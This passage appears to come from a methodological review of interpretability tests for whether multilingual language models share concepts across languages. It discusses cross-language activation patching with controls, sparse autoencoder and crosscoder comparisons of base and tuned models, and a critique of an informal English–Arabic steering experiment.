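The team then tested whether one model could use another's activations. They found the rotation that best mapped English activations onto German ones for translated sentences. They then used it to insert a country from an English prompt into a German prompt about a different country's capital. This raised the probability of the inserted country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the activation came from the German model. Random activations with the same overall statistics did so about half the time. Without the rotation, English activations did worse than chance.

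The paper describes the 85% as flipping the prediction, but the measure counts any rise in probability, even if the model's answer doesn't change. The team also picked the starting layer that gave the best results for each language. Still, English activations worked in all five target languages, including Japanese and Chinese, so separately trained models seem to end up with similar internal arrangements.

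A test of fine-tuning should therefore require swaps to work without a rotation. If English and French share a signal within one model, the model should be able to use the English activation unchanged when it processes French text. If the swap worked without a rotation before English tuning but needs one afterwards, the model still arranges concepts similarly in the two languages, though they no longer share the signal.

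The Goldfish models also became more similar as their training data grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, and better models tended to be more similar. If English tuning makes a model worse at French, CKA could therefore fall even if what the languages share stays the same.

### Equivalent and unrelated patches

Ravisankar and colleagues also show why a successful patch needs a control. They took 148 reading questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but wrongly in Italian. They copied the English activation at the second-to-last token into the Italian run, then checked whether the model chose the right letter.

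Patching in the English activation at layer 14 corrected 68.9% of the answers. But the activation might have carried only the correct letter, such as B, so the team also patched from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. Only 41.2% of the answers needed the patch from the equivalent question. The other 27.7%, about two-fifths of the apparent successes, didn't depend on the question's content.

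Copying the final token's activation into the Italian run at the last layer corrects nearly every answer, because the run's own earlier computation then has little effect on the output. A high success rate in a late layer is therefore not evidence of shared concepts.

With the control, the result at layer 14 is fairly good evidence that the Italian run can use content from the English run. The result is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that poor alignment caused the wrong answers. By layer 14, the English activation may already contain part of the solution, so the patch could correct the answer regardless of what caused the error in Italian.

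For the opposites test, the team can patch the concept "hot" into the French prompt and count how often the answer becomes "froid". Suppose this happens 60% of the time when the patch comes from an English prompt, 80% when it comes from another French prompt, and 10% when it is an unrelated English word. After subtracting the 10% baseline from both, the English patch has (60 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 71%, of the French patch's effect. This percentage can replace $S$ in the contrast and, unlike the head maps, it measures shared effect.

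### Similar features that can't replace each other

Bogdanov and Huang tested whether features that look shared are interchangeable. They recorded how five models solved the same maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each of 78 layers. They also trained a second kind, GI-SAE, with an added objective that rewards similar features for the same problem in any language and different features for different problems.

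They then took the features that were active for the same problem in two languages and gave them the other language's values. They left the reconstruction error unchanged so it couldn't affect the result, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed for each feature they swapped. A smaller change suggests the features are more interchangeable.

| Model | Active features shared, ordinary autoencoder | Average rise in CKA with GI-SAE | Layers where GI-SAE features swapped better |
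|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

GI-SAE raised the similarity between languages in every model, but it made features consistently easier to swap only in the two Qwen models. In Gemma, the languages shared around 90% of their active features even with the ordinary autoencoder, yet swapping the values of features between languages changed the most probable next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. Two languages can therefore activate the same features at values that aren't interchangeable.

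The models stayed the same throughout, so the average CKA rise of 0.57 in Llama came only from using a different autoencoder. If a base model and its tuned version each had their own autoencoder, a similar rise between them would not show that fine-tuning had changed the sharing.

A small change after a swap could also mean that the features hardly matter. Bogdanov and Huang therefore swapped in values from a different problem and values shuffled among the shared features. In 25 of 28 comparisons, these disrupted the model more than the right values did, which supports their interpretation.

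The same-language control is less useful. There was only one solution per problem in each language, so the control presumably replaced a solution's values with themselves, which changes nothing. Using values from a second French solution to the same problem would show how much of the disruption comes from changing the language and how much from using a different solution.

### Tools trained on English text

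An autoencoder trained mostly on English may miss French features. To check, the team can train English-only and multilingual versions, as *Multilingual Steering by Design* did, and see whether the contrast has the same sign with both. Head patching and whole-activation swaps avoid the problem because they don't need an autoencoder.

The team should also report how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs each language in each version of the model. Qian and Scherrer use

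$$\text{fidelity}=1-\frac{\lVert \hat h-h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $h$ is the activation and $\hat h$ its reconstruction. If fidelity in French drops from 0.85 to 0.70 after English tuning but stays the same in English, the French features may seem to have disappeared only because the autoencoder can no longer represent them.

Choosing a layer after seeing the results can also give a misleading answer. *Multilingual Steering by Design* offers a rule for choosing it beforehand. The rule computes a vector for each language, correlates the vectors, and measures how much of the variation lies along their main common direction. It selects the layer where this share is about half, so that common and language-specific structure are balanced. The rule was developed for steering, so this layer may not be the best one for finding a concept circuit, but choosing it in advance prevents the team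 from searching for the layer with the largest effect.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids the mismatch between separately trained autoencoders by learning one dictionary for two models. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Both models read the same text $x$, and the crosscoder reconstructs their activations as

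$$h^{\text{base}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad h^{\text{chat}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}$$

Feature $j$ has one activation, $f_j(x)$, for both models, but a separate vector for each. If the base vector has length zero and the chat vector doesn't, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. If the lengths are similar, the two models seem to share the feature.

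The usual training penalty, which grows with the lengths of the vectors, can make this go wrong in two ways. It can shrink a short base vector to zero even though the base model uses the feature a little. The crosscoder can also represent one concept with different features in the two models. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, one apparently only in the base model and the other only in the chat model, that pointed in exactly the same direction. In a study of English tuning, such a pair could make the model appear to have dropped a shared feature and learned a new one.

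To catch these errors, the team calculated how much of each feature's chat vector was needed to best explain each model's activations. If the ratio of the base amount to the chat amount is close to zero, the feature really is specific to the chat model, while a ratio close to one means both models have it. With the usual penalty, most of the 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model failed this check. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, without penalising length, mostly avoided the problem.

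About 40% of this better crosscoder's chat-only features responded mainly to the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Comparing the English-tuned version only with the base model would therefore find many features related to the chat format. The mixed version learns the same format, so comparing the English-tuned version with it avoids this problem.

The crosscoder also misses much of the difference in behaviour between the base and chat models. Over whole answers, its reconstruction error contained at least as much of that difference as its features did. Minder and colleagues add that they can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started responding to different text. This is a serious problem here because we are looking for shared features that stop responding to French. Each crosscoder feature has the same activation for both models, so the crosscoder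 can only represent such a change by adding features.

Ordinary crosscoders also tend to find shared features more easily than features specific to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) counter this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. In a test with known concepts, their version found more of the model-specific concepts but usually produced more false positives.

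Similar lengths don't guarantee similar directions either. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found features that were classed as shared because of their lengths but pointed in opposite directions in the two models. This is less likely in two copies tuned from the same base, but easy to check.

A crosscoder can also cover more than two sources. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared checkpoints from pretraining and estimated how much each feature affected the model's behaviour. The same approach could compare the base, English and mixed versions. *ChronoLens* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026) trained a crosscoder with a separate set of vectors for each of five languages. It matched sentences by length instead of meaning, which suits its study of how languages change over time. A test of shared concepts would need translations, because otherwise a single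 list of activations would have to describe five unrelated sentences.

### An English–Arabic comparison without these controls

An informal experiment on the base version of Gemma 2 2B shows how easily a comparison between languages can mislead. The researcher took the features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for an invented person, and added them to a prompt about the invented person's sport. In English, the probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5% at double strength. In Arabic, the probability of the word for "ball" rose from 18.7% to 28.0% at normal strength but dropped to 5.2% at double strength. The researcher concluded that Arabic circuits work within a narrower range.

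But "basketball" and "ball" aren't equivalent answers, because the Arabic word for "ball" begins the names of several sports. It was also much more probable from the start. The model was less accurate in Arabic, where it placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Only three people or places were tested, so the difference could come from the words, the model's knowledge or the particular examples.

Switching off the 4,697 features specific to Jordan lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but in a control, switching off the same number of random features lowered it by about 29. Almost all of the effect therefore came from removing so many features at once.

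### What each result would mean

Finding no change is informative only if the test could have detected one. One way to check is to train another version of the model to give opposites in English but synonyms in French, using prompts with the same wording, which should reduce how much the two languages share. If the similarity measures barely change for this version, finding no change after ordinary English tuning is little evidence that the sharing stayed the same.

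If English-to-French swaps stop working but swaps between French and Finnish still work, English has probably moved away from the other languages. If both fail, the separation is more general.

The table compares the English-tuned version with the mixed version. It is for tests in which the team has made the model answer in French, so that a reply in the wrong language isn't counted as a missing concept. The map similarity values are corrected for noise.

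| French-to-French swaps | English-to-French swaps | Map similarity | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | The languages still share the circuit |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged, but each language's map differs from its own map in the base model | The languages still share a circuit, which now uses different heads |
| Weaker | Weaker by the same proportion | Unchanged | The circuit is weaker but still shared |
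| Unchanged | Mostly fail | Lower | The circuits have separated |
| Unchanged | Mostly fail | Unchanged | The languages use the same heads but no longer share the signal |
| Mostly fail | Mostly fail | Too noisy to interpret | Tuning has damaged the French circuit, and the test can't show whether it is still shared |
| Any change that is equally large for the control task | The same | The same | Tuning has changed something more general than opposites |
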